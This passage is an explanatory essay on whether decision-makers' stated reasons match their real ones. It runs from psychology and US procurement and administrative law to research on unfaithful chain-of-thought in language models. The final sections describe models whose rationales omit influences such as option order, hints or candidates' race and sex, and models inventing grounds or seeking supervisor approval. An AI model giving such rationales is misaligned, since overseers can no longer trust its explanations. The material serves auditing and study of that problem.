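Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer would. Critics doubt that the stocking study proves this. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2014 review that shoppers probably looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred the latest one unless it seemed worse. Position would then have affected the choice only by setting the order of comparison, and shoppers who said "it seemed the best" could have been honestly reporting their last comparison.

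In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they usually gave reasons for the choice they hadn't made. Some praised details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which can't have been why they chose the other photograph. The researchers call this choice blindness.

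They later found it among supermarket shoppers tasting jam and tea, and in a survey where people defended the opposite of a moral position they had just marked. Most of these were quick choices with nothing at stake, so the results may not apply well to a buyer who has spent a week on a contract. But they do show that people can give a fluent and specific explanation based on a reason they never had.

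### Choosing the criteria first

In hiring, the reasons people give can hide a preference they might not want to admit. In a study published in 2004, Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley asked men to choose between two candidates for a job at a construction company, one with more education and the other with more experience. When the researchers left out the candidates' sex, about three quarters chose the better-educated one. When that candidate was a woman and her rival a man, fewer than half chose her, and participants were less likely to call education the most important criterion.

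Each of these men could have written a respectable rationale, since experience does matter in construction. The bias shows up only in a comparison between groups whose candidates had swapped qualifications.

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen examined how people shift their hiring criteria. Participants considered a man and a woman for police chief, one streetwise and the other well educated. They judged each candidate's strengths accurately but rated education as more important to the job when the man had it than when the woman did. In a further experiment, the discrimination disappeared among participants who committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' sex.

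The samples were small by today's standards, and attitudes to women as police chiefs have probably changed since. The remedy still makes sense whatever the direction of the bias, because people can't adjust the criteria to suit a favourite they haven't met. But the criteria have to be specific enough to constrain the choice. If the hospital commits only to "value for money", it can still call either supplier the better value once it has seen the offers.

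Another remedy leaves less to judgment by having evaluators score each measure separately and then combine the scores by a fixed rule. Weiler describes a 2004 study by Roberts and colleagues in which doing this with 16 scorecard measures reduced the neglect of unique measures, even though evaluators could still adjust the final result.

In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argued that inventing reasons after acting can help people, because habits, instincts and social norms often contain useful information that they can't put into words. When people ask what beliefs and aims would have made their action sensible, they turn some of that information into a form they can reason with. For example, a buyer who has always avoided a certain supplier might look for a justification and realise that its contracts are hard to leave. The buyer can then use that reason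 in the next choice, even though it didn't consciously guide the earlier ones.

Rationalizing a choice is useful only if whatever produced the choice was responding to something worthwhile. A buyer who rationalizes a habit of picking the first name on the list will learn nothing useful and may come to believe something false about the supplier. The benefit Cushman describes also goes to the person rationalizing, and does not help a reviewer who wants to know why the hospital chose Alder.

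### What could carry over to a language model

Some of these results depend on feelings that an agent may not have. In the experiment on political opinions, accountable participants felt more nervous and embarrassed than the others. Tetlock stresses that people should respect their audience, and the decision-makers who poured money into a failing policy were worried about their jobs. If people anticipate objections because they fear looking foolish, telling an agent that it will face questions may have no effect. The hospital could instead ask the agent to give the strongest objection to each supplier before choosing one.

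With a language model, timing matters for a simpler reason. The model writes in sequence, and what it has already written influences what comes next. If it has already chosen "Alder", it can make the rationale fit that choice, even with no pride involved. Reasons written first can influence the choice, but they may not, and the model may already favour one supplier when it starts to write.

Conformity doesn't require embarrassment either. Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that an agent that treats approval as success checks its work against what it predicts its supervisor will approve, and so learns the supervisor's preferences instead of the task. The hospital has to tell the agent its aims so that the agent can serve them, but it can state its criteria without revealing that the manager already likes Alder.

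Even a rational agent could do worse under review. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) describes situations in which a rational but poorly informed overseer rewards bad actions over good ones, so that accountability makes the agent less likely to serve the overseer's interests. Suppose the manager can see prices but can't judge security. An agent that wants approval then has reason to pick Alder even if it knows Birch is better. Training the agent to be calmer or more self-critical wouldn't help, because the manager still couldn't judge security.

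The dilution effect is harder to predict in agents. The students overused trivia because they were trying to use everything they had been given, and an agent told to write a thorough rationale might likewise give too much weight to trivia in a supplier's brochure. The hospital could check by adding a few irrelevant facts to an offer and seeing whether the agent's choice changes.

Committing to criteria in advance should be easier with an agent than with a hiring committee. A manager who has met the candidates can't forget them, but the hospital can have one run of the agent set the weights before any offers arrive. It can then give the offers, with the suppliers' names removed, to a fresh run. Software can lock the weights between the two runs. The second run might still not use them, just as Weiler's participants didn't use the weights they reported. But if the locked weights are 0.5 for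 cost, 0.3 for security and 0.2 for speed, and the agent scores the offers as before and then picks Birch, the hospital knows that something other than those weights decided the purchase.

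## How courts and procurement offices review written reasons

If the hospital locked its weights before any offers arrived, it would be following a stricter version of the rules for US government buyers. These buyers must publish their criteria before anyone bids, and the official who makes the choice must write down the reasons. A losing bidder can then challenge those reasons before an outside reviewer. Courts similarly review the reasons government agencies give for their decisions, and some companies must explain automated decisions to the people they affect.

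### The rule for tradeoffs

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) sets the rules for US government purchasing. Under *15.308 Source selection decision*, one official, the source selection authority, compares the offers against every criterion in the published request and makes the choice. That official must exercise independent judgment and write a rationale for any tradeoffs, including what the government gets for any extra cost, but doesn't have to quantify the tradeoffs.

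The government is rewriting the whole FAR. The new text, *FAR Overhaul*, moves this duty to section 15.205 and leaves it almost unchanged. The old section stated that the official could use reports and analyses prepared by others. The new one omits that statement but still requires independent judgment.

The old text is still the codified regulation, but virtually all federal agencies have adopted the new texts, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). In *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, Koses (2025) told staff at the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, to use the new Part 15 from 3 November 2025. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, proposed the new Part 15 on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October. It gave no date for a final rule.

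Suppose the hospital belonged to the federal government and the storage contract were large enough for these rules to apply. Before asking for offers, the hospital would have to announce that it would judge them on cost, security and recovery speed, and say how important each factor was. It would also have to state whether security and speed together counted for significantly more than cost, about the same, or significantly less. If it then chose Birch, the official would have to explain why Birch's newer audit and other strengths were worth another $11,000 a year.

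Because the official doesn't have to quantify anything, the explanation can be loose. One official could write that a recent audit justifies the extra $11,000 because a breach of patient records would be very damaging. Another could choose Alder and write that its older audit still gives enough assurance and the money would do more good elsewhere. Both reasons are sensible, and each is consistent with many sets of weights. The published order of importance narrows the choice somewhat, since the second official would have to explain more if the hospital had announced that security mattered far more than cost.

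The rules' vocabulary is also loose. Evaluators must assess each offer's strengths, deficiencies, significant weaknesses and risks, and the new text defines a weakness as a flaw that makes unsuccessful performance more likely. In *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15* (2025), Edwards objected that nobody can tell what "flaw" means there. Edwards also proposed reorganizing the rules so that one section covers documenting the evaluations and rankings and another covers documenting the selection. Separate sections would help a reviewer distinguish a mistake about Alder's audit from a questionable view of how much audits matter.

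Agencies can sometimes avoid the tradeoff by setting minimum standards and buying the cheapest offer that meets them. The hospital's agent gave this kind of reason when it replied that both suppliers met the security standard and Alder cost less. But outside the Defense Department, officials may use this method only when they expect little or no value from anything above the minimum, and they must document why it is justified. They must also avoid it as far as practicable when buying mainly information technology, cybersecurity or health care services. A federal hospital would probably have to explain why it ignored Birch's better security, even if the agent described its reasoning accurately.

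As of October 2026, no federal acquisition rule governed how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). The official who signs must still exercise independent judgment. An official who approved an AI agent's memo without reading it would break that requirement, but the memo would not show it.

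### What a losing bidder can see

Within three days of awarding a contract, the agency must give the losing bidders it seriously considered the winner's name and a general explanation of why it didn't accept their offers. It can leave out the explanation if the winning price makes the reason obvious. Bidders can also ask for a debriefing, but they don't necessarily get the official's memo.

Losing bidders usually have to protest to get the memo. Many protests go to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress and rules on contract disputes. The contracting agency then hands over the relevant parts of its file. The losing bidder's lawyers can often see confidential material under a protective order that keeps it from their client, so a skilled and motivated critic reads the rationale alongside the documents behind it.

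Greenberg Traurig's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) describes a June 2026 FAR Council proposal for protests that go to the purchasing agency instead of GAO. Where independent review is available, the bidder would be entitled to a redacted copy of the decision document. Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council Releases Multiple RFO Proposed Rules* adds that bidders would see the redacted technical evaluation and could raise new objections based on what they found.

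### A protest GAO upheld

Castro & Company submitted the lowest bid for work at the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The FEC found the bid technically acceptable but chose a more expensive firm, CME. Castro protested, and GAO ruled in its favour in November 2025.

GAO first explained that the official had to decide whether a better offer was worth its higher price. SmallGovCon's *GAO Checks the Math* explains that an agency must give price meaningful consideration even if it has announced that price matters less than the other criteria. An agency that pays more for a higher-rated offer needs a rational explanation of why that offer is worth the extra money.

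GAO then looked for that comparison in the file. The FEC had compared CME's offer with other vendors' offers but not Castro's, according to Centre Law Group's *GAO’s Castro Decision*. The file showed no consideration of Castro's technical merits or price. Since Castro was still eligible for the contract, GAO found the decision unreasonable.

The law firm Pillsbury describes two other complaints from Castro. The evaluators had marked its offer down for lacking "timeline details" and a "structured response", and Castro argued that nothing in the published request supported those criticisms. The second complaint concerned a CME employee who also worked on another FEC contract, close to the official who made the choice. GAO found that the FEC had not properly investigated or documented this possible conflict of interest.

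GAO could compare the list of eligible bidders with the bidders in the tradeoff, and check whether anyone had looked into the conflict, without having to find out what the official had been thinking. An operator could make similar checks on an agent. If three suppliers qualified but the agent compared only two in its rationale, something has gone wrong, whether or not the agent described its reasons faithfully.

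An official who compares the right bidders must still give a real reason for preferring one. PubKGroup's *Agency Argues Tradeoff Was Result of Extensively Exercised Independent Judgment* describes a case in which the US Department of Agriculture received eight offers for business and cloud services and compared the two cheapest, from Alpha Omega and Synergy. Their ratings were similar. The contracting officer thought Synergy was stronger on the most important criteria and wrote that, although slightly more expensive, it offered "incredible value". Alpha Omega complained that this didn't explain the choice. The department replied that the officer had exercised independent judgment, but GAO rejected the department's argument.

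An agency may need to explain choosing a cheaper offer just as fully. The Defense Intelligence Agency told bidders that their technical and management approach mattered more than price, then chose a cheaper offer over ManTech's higher-rated one. The agency argued that it didn't have to document every consideration at length. GAO found no meaningful comparison of the offers and no explanation of why ManTech's advantages weren't worth the extra cost, PubKGroup reports.

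### A protest GAO rejected

In another case, a losing bidder challenged an award to a much more expensive competitor. GAO treated the bidder's two complaints about the agency's reasons quite differently.

The bidder first complained about the agency's short explanation, which was issued after the protest began and lacked details of the technical evaluation and the tradeoff. PubKGroup reports that GAO dismissed this complaint as procedural because a poor explanation to the losing bidder after the award didn't make the award itself improper.

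The bidder then argued that such a large price difference needed explicit support in the decision documents. GAO found that the agency had carried out a tradeoff and documented it thoroughly, citing the winner's better technical score and particular features of its offer. GAO concluded that these reasons justified the higher price and rejected the complaint.

GAO applies a fairly settled test in other cases. In 2026, it denied protests from two bidders for an Army fuel-maintenance contract because the tradeoff was reasonable, adequately documented and consistent with the published terms. A bidder can lose even if it convinces GAO that it would have been a good choice. In *DarkStar Intelligence, LLC* (2026), GAO rejected a claim that the Air Force had failed to consider price when it bought intelligence support.

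This leaves room for an official to choose for one reason and write down another. GAO can check that the winner has the features described in the memo, that the buyer announced the relevant criteria, and that someone considered the price. If Birch had the better audit and also employed the official's old friend, a memo about the audit might pass all these checks. GAO would need separate evidence of the friendship, as it had of the possible conflict at the FEC.

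### Does review change who wins?

GAO recommends a remedy, often that the agency evaluate the offers again and make a new decision, and agencies nearly always comply. GAO can't normally give the contract to the protester, and the new decision can favour the same supplier. For example, the Department of Agriculture could have replaced "incredible value" with two pages on Synergy's strengths and still bought from Synergy.

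In the 2024 fiscal year, GAO sustained 61 of the 386 protests it decided on their merits, or about 16%. Protesters got some relief in roughly half of all cases, mostly because agencies voluntarily took corrective action before GAO ruled. These figures count cases in which an agency acted in response to a protest, so they don't show how often a different bidder ended up with the contract. They also leave out officials who changed their minds while writing the memo, or whose lawyers made them rewrite it.

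An agency can also try to improve its reasons during the protest. In *Boeing Sikorsky Aircraft Support* (1997), GAO explained that it gives little weight to new judgments made under the pressure of a dispute. It accepts later explanations that fill in missing details if they are credible and consistent with what the agency wrote at the time. A hospital could treat an agent's answers to follow-up questions the same way. If the agent first mentions Alder's support hours in one of those answers, the hospital should trust that reason less than a fuller account of the price comparison already in the file.

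### Reasons that come too late

American courts apply a stricter rule to federal agencies, which goes back to *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a dispute over the reorganisation of a utility company. While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering the plans, the company's managers bought preferred shares, which they expected to exchange for shares in the new company. The SEC found no fraud, but it refused to let them profit and ordered them to give up the shares for what they had paid plus interest.

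The SEC based its order on duties that courts had already imposed on company managers, but the Supreme Court found that those duties didn't prohibit the purchases. The SEC's lawyers argued that its experience with reorganisations also supported the order. The Court refused to consider this argument because the SEC hadn't relied on that experience when it made the decision. A court has to judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. If those reasons are inadequate, the court normally sends the case back to the agency, even if the court can think of better ones.

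Congress had asked the SEC to make this judgment, and the Court couldn't tell whether the SEC would have made the same one for a different reason. The SEC reconsidered and issued essentially the same order, this time based on its experience and the statute. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947, so the managers lost their profit four years after winning their first case.

The rule is still in force, and the Supreme Court applied it in *Calcutt v. FDIC* in 2023. Its best-known recent use, in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), shows that a rule about reasons can sometimes decide what happens to people. The case concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), under which about 700,000 immigrants who had arrived as children were allowed to work and were protected from deportation.

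In 2017 the department's acting head, Elaine Duke, ended the programme in a short memo that relied on the attorney general's view that it was illegal. A lower court found this explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to improve it. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, could have made a new decision and given new reasons for it. Instead, she stood by the original decision and wrote a second memo with reasons Duke hadn't given.

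The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Nielsen could elaborate on Duke's reasons but not add to them. The Court therefore judged the decision on the reasons in Duke's memo, which had two serious gaps. Duke hadn't considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the work permits and other benefits, although the legal objection was mainly to the benefits. She also hadn't addressed how people had relied on the programme when they enrolled in degrees, started businesses or bought homes.

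Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the ban on later reasons was meant for lawyers defending an agency in court, not for the agency's head. He saw little point in making the department issue a new decision when it could simply include Nielsen's reasons in it. The majority thought an agency should have to defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time, so that people could respond to those reasons without having them change.

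The delay mattered more than Kavanaugh's argument suggests. In July 2020 the department restricted DACA while it reconsidered the programme, but a federal court set the restrictions aside because the acting secretary who issued them didn't lawfully hold the office. The administration left office the next January without ending DACA.

To apply the *Chenery* rule, a reviewer needs only the original rationale and a reliable date. An operator could easily make this possible for an agent by having its software store each rationale before the order goes out. The agent then couldn't improve its rationale after a complaint. But it could still choose Alder first and find reasons a moment later, and the stored rationale wouldn't show which reason led to the choice.

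### A reason that didn't fit the evidence

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows what it can take to expose a false reason. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, announced in 2018 that the 2020 census would ask whether people were citizens. He wrote in a memo that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

The memo's reasoning was good enough. Census Bureau officials had warned that the question would discourage some households from replying and that existing government records would give better data. Ross had considered their advice and explained why he disagreed. Five justices held that his choice was reasonable on the evidence, and he would have won if they had looked only at the memo and the arguments for and against the question.

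But the challengers had obtained more evidence, including over 12,000 pages that the government added to its original file and officials' answers under oath. The documents showed that Ross had started trying to add the question about a week after taking office, with no sign of interest in voting rights. Ross's policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question, and thought his job was to "find the best rationale". The director tried to get the Department of Homeland Security to request the question, then the Justice Department office that runs the immigration courts, before anyone turned to voting rights.

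Commerce officials then helped to draft the Justice Department's request. The Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of providing the data, but the Justice Department refused, which was odd if it needed the data badly. A different majority of five, which also included Chief Justice John Roberts, concluded that the voting-rights reason was "contrived" and sent the decision back. With the deadline for printing census forms approaching, the government dropped the question.

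The Court found too great a mismatch between Ross's explanation and the sequence of events. No single document proved his real reason, and the Court didn't say what it thought that reason was. It also accepted that officials may have unstated political motives alongside their stated ones, so a rationale doesn't have to list everything that influenced a choice. Justice Clarence Thomas complained in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

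Courts rarely get this kind of evidence, because they normally review the agency's own file and don't question officials about their thinking. To go further, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith. The hospital, by contrast, can log every search, draft and message from its agent and inspect the log at any time. If the log shows that the agent filled in an order for Alder before it opened Birch's offer, the hospital has reason to doubt a rationale that describes a careful comparison of the two. The log would help less if the agent opened both offers, chose whichever was listed first, and then cited price, because the order of events would not contradict that rationale.

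### Choices nobody had to explain

A rule about reasons must also specify which decisions need them. In Virginia, judges sentencing people for nonviolent felonies received a recommended range and had to give written reasons for going outside it. The state then introduced a risk score that predicted reoffending, and used it to recommend some low-risk defendants for an alternative to prison.

The state widened the guideline range to make room for the recommendation, so judges complied with the guidelines whether they followed the advice and chose an alternative to prison or ignored it and imposed the usual prison sentence. As Lumbroso points out, they didn't have to explain their choice. The state published an annual count of how often judges complied, but the count couldn't show why they had used or ignored the recommendation.

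In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges responded to risk scores by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges also tended to be lenient with young defendants, even though the scoring system treated youth as a sign of higher risk.

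At the same risk score, Black defendants received sentences 12–24% longer than white defendants. The gap remained when the researchers accounted for the guidelines and for differences between judges. It also barely changed when they used an alternative score that included race, built to test whether Black defendants were riskier than their official scores implied. The score itself produced a separate disparity. Among people with the same recommended sentence under the guidelines, Black defendants were ten percentage points less likely to count as low-risk.

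The estimated change in the racial gap in sentences was small and not statistically significant, so the evidence doesn't show that adopting the score made the gap worse. It also doesn't show what any particular judge was thinking, or that written reasons would have reduced the gap, since judges might have written about a defendant's job or family and passed the same sentences. As with the biased hiring choices, each explanation could have looked acceptable by itself, and the pattern appeared only when researchers compared many defendants.

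A hospital could make the same mistake by requiring a rationale only when its agent spends more than $60,000. Alder and Birch both cost less than that, so the agent could choose either without giving reasons, even if it gave up a lot of security. The hospital would cover more important choices by requiring reasons whenever the cheapest supplier isn't the safest.

In New Jersey, a judge who decides a civil case without a jury must set out the facts and the legal conclusions. Lumbroso cites *Curtis v. Finneran* (1980), in which the state's Supreme Court reversed a judgment because the judge hadn't explained how he had estimated the award, which left the other side without the reasoning it needed to challenge the amount.

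### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders must also explain refusals, including those made by a computer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or didn't score enough points isn't enough. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rule, proposed changes to how Regulation B treats discrimination, but didn't propose removing this duty.

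The official commentary on Regulation B requires something close to faithfulness. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't omit a principal factor because it looks strange. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily against them, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. A lender would break the rule by giving a plausible reason that played no part in the refusal, whereas GAO might have no way to object to such a reason in a procurement memo.

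But a system with several factors may not have an obvious principal reason. The commentary suggests two ways to find one. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest short become the reasons. Suppose a lender requires 70 points and an applicant gets 55:

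| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 4 | 32 | 12 |
| Payment history | 30 | 36 | 6 | 40 | 10 |
| Time at current address | 5 | 12 | 7 | 13 | 8 |

The main reason is time at the current address under the first method and income under the second. Both answers are true, and the applicant, the scores and the decision are the same. The answers differ because "why did this person fail?" can mean "what separated them from people who barely passed?" or "what was unusual about them?". An agent that gives one main reason for choosing Alder may be comparing it with Birch or with suppliers in general, and a reviewer should know which comparison it made.

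The notice gives applicants little to check. The lender can write "length of residence" without explaining why this counted against the applicant or how long would have been enough. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any errors in it, which may be their most useful check. A regulator with access to the scoring system can also check whether the stated factors had the largest shortfalls. The notice doesn't oblige the lender to reconsider, so its effect on the decision depends on someone finding a mistake, or on the applicant improving their finances and reapplying.

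### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's highest court has gone further in describing what a useful explanation might contain. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, decided 27 February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found CK not creditworthy enough. CK asked how the agency had reached that result and spent years trying to get a proper answer.

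The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in CK's position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complicated formula or a description of every step of the calculation isn't enough, because few people could use either to contest the result.

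The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This resembles the proposal that every important decision should state the condition that would have reversed it. The applicant in the table couldn't predict the result of another application from a notice about "length of residence", but could from a notice that eight more years at the same address would have been enough. Someone with access to the system could check that prediction by changing that one figure and seeing whether the applicant passes.

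CK couldn't run that test alone. Dun & Bradstreet also argued that parts of its method were trade secrets, which Austrian law generally let companies withhold. The Court ruled that a country can't automatically exempt trade secrets from disclosure. The company has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's and decides how much to disclose. The person affected may therefore get a short explanation while a better-equipped reviewer sees the material behind it. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought that checking the explanation would also require other people's anonymised scores, calculated by the same rule.

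The judgment applies throughout the EU. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the GDPR's article on automated decisions and making it easier for companies to refuse abusive requests for information, but it didn't propose deleting the right CK had relied on. The Court left it to the judges in Vienna to decide whether Dun & Bradstreet had explained enough. They couldn't order the phone company to give CK a contract under that right, though a usable explanation might have given CK grounds to contest the refusal.

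## Whether a model's rationale names what moved its choice

A court expert can test a credit agency's explanation by changing one figure in the applicant's file and recalculating the score. Researchers test language models similarly, and the hospital could do the same with its purchasing agent.

Suppose the hospital suspects that the agent picks whichever supplier is listed first. It runs the agent once with Alder first and once with Birch first, changing nothing else. If the agent picks Alder the first time and Birch the second, the order probably moved the choice. The hospital then reads both rationales to see whether either mentions the order. In this kind of test, called a perturbation test, the tester changes one feature of a case, runs the agent again, and compares its choice with what the rationale implies it would choose. A rationale that cites only the $11,000 saving implies that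 reordering the offers will not change the choice.

One pair of runs proves little, because language models usually choose words partly at random and can answer the same question differently. Testers therefore use many cases and count the changes in each direction. Say the hospital tries 1,000 pairs of offers in both orders. In 60 pairs the cheaper supplier wins only when it comes first, and in 20 it wins only when it comes second. If order had no effect, the 80 changes should split about evenly. McNemar's test, the usual check, squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum, giving (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20. Random changes would produce a figure that large less than once in 100,000 tries. Order still matters in only a few purchases, since coming first raises the cheaper supplier's chance of winning by (60 − 20) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points.

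### Omissions and false reasons

A model's rationale can leave out a factor that influenced its choice, or cite one that didn't. Omissions are easier to prove. If reordering the offers regularly changes which one the model picks, and its rationales never mention order, then they omit a factor that influenced the choice.

Proving that a stated reason is false takes more work. Suppose the agent writes that recovery speed helped Alder win. The hospital lowers Alder's speed score from 7 to 6, the same as Birch's, and the agent still picks Alder. Speed may still have counted. With weights of 0.5 for cost, 0.3 for security and 0.2 for speed, Alder leads by 6.9 to 6.4, and the lower speed score only reduces its total to 6.7. The hospital would have to start with closer totals. If Alder's cost score were 7.2 instead of 8, its total would be 6.5, and the same drop in speed would reduce it to 6.3,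 so the agent would pick Birch.

Most experiments test whether a model omits a factor that influenced its choice, and most examine the chain of thought rather than a text written for a reviewer. The results are still relevant to rationales, because an agent that leaves a factor out of its chain of thought seems unlikely to add it when it writes for a reviewer.

### Hints and shortened reasoning

Two 2023 papers started much of this research. In one of them, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues gave models sets of similar cases that differed in a biasing feature. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the feature affected the models' answers, but their reasoning never mentioned it.

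In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer straight away. If the model's answer after two sentences is already the answer it gives after all ten, the other eight probably didn't contribute. They caution that a model can write its reasons before its answer without those reasons causing the answer, and that reasons it finds after settling on an answer can still be accurate.

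Lanham and colleagues' measure also depends on how hard the problem is for the model. A model that can do a sum without working will give the same answer however much of its working the tester removes. Within one family of models, they found that a middle-sized one relied on its reasoning more than smaller and larger ones did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examined that result and raised the concern that what the measure counts as unfaithfulness may reflect the model's accuracy.

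Chen and colleagues applied a hint test to newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The tester inserts a hint at some answer into the question. If the hint changes the model's answer, the reasoning counts as faithful only if it mentions the hint, and often it doesn't. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that this standard is too strict, because it assumes that a model could turn everything it computes into a neat step-by-step account. The objection is fair, since a text can hold only so much, but it is weaker when the reasoning omits the one thing that changed the answer.

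Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that planted hints sway newer models less often, so the test detects less unfaithfulness. A model that ignores hints may still be unfaithful about other influences on its choices.

### The same answer to opposite questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used a test that needs no hint. They asked models a question and its reverse in separate conversations. For example, when they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, it wrote that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina, in the Southern, so the answer was no. When they asked whether the Salar is south of the river, the model wrote that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south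 of each other, and again answered no.

Either answer looks reasonable to someone who sees only one. The model repeatedly gave both, answering no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and wrongly answering no in 126 of 200 attempts at its reverse.

The researchers had 15 models answer each question in 4,834 such pairs ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one question than on the other, leaned towards yes or no on that whole type of question, and made its mistakes in the same direction as the lean. GPT-4o-mini gave unfaithful answers on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it could reason before answering, on 0.04%. When allowed to reason at much greater length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse, because it invented grounds for answering some questions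 that it had previously declined for lack of information.

Arcuschin and colleagues accept that the models may not have been rationalising, because rewording a question might lead a model to recall different facts and so give a different answer. They give two reasons to doubt this explanation. Models sometimes changed the facts to suit the answer, for instance by giving the same film two different release dates. The researchers could also partly detect the lean towards yes or no in a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning.

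The contradiction shows because these questions have right answers. Purchasing decisions rarely do, but the hospital can use the same method. It can ask the agent in one run whether Alder is the better offer, and in another whether Birch is. If the agent answers yes to both, something other than its stated reasons is influencing its answers, however good each rationale looks.

### Hiring decisions that omit race and sex

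In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran the best-known test on a realistic decision. They had models screen real résumés from information technology workers and changed only the details that signal race or sex, such as the name. They told all the models not to discriminate.

With a bare prompt, the instructions nearly eliminated the bias. It came back when the researchers added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points. The difference favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men for every model and company tested. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description of itself, which the researchers suspected was the cause, made little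 difference.

Karvonen and Marks then checked the models' stated reasons with a keyword search and with GPT-4o, and found no case in which a model mentioned race or sex when justifying its decision. They examined Claude Sonnet 4 most closely, which interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often in one setting. Its decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 résumés, and its reasoning didn't acknowledge the signal in any of them.

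The instruction not to discriminate may explain some of these omissions. A model told to ignore race has a reason not to mention it, so the models might have mentioned a factor more often if nobody had forbidden it. But this should do little to reassure an employer, because rationales matter most for factors that a decision-maker isn't supposed to use.

Changing the name on a résumé could also signal more than race or sex, and changing a college affiliation certainly does. When Karvonen and Marks added a link to Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black colleges, some models favoured those candidates over otherwise identical ones linked to Georgetown or Emory, but prestige might explain that. So they used a separate set of invented cases to find the directions in a model's internal activity that track race and sex, and set each to a neutral midpoint while the model read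 the résumés. The bias fell below 2.5 points throughout, and usually below 1. This is stronger evidence than the edited résumés alone because it connects the changed decisions to the model's representation of race and sex. A hospital renting a model over the internet couldn't run this test, because the test requires access to the model's internals.

### Looking for factors nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks knew what to look for, but the hospital might suspect list order and never think of the tone of a supplier's cover letter. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads 30 sample cases, suggests features that might affect the decision, and writes versions of a case with and without each one. The model under test decides both versions, and McNemar's test shows whether the feature shifts decisions in one direction more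 than the other. Because the method tries many features, the researchers require stronger evidence for each, so that a few don't pass by chance. They also drop any feature that the model cites in more than 30% of the cases in which its decision changed. The remaining features affect the model's decisions but mostly go unmentioned in its rationales.

They tried this on seven models that screened job candidates, loan applications and university applicants. They found the same leanings on race and sex as Karvonen and Marks had, mostly of 3 to 5 points, and some others that nobody had looked for. Both Gemma 3 models they tested approved more loans when the applicant wrote formally, and QwQ-32B preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish, though the job description didn't ask for any language.

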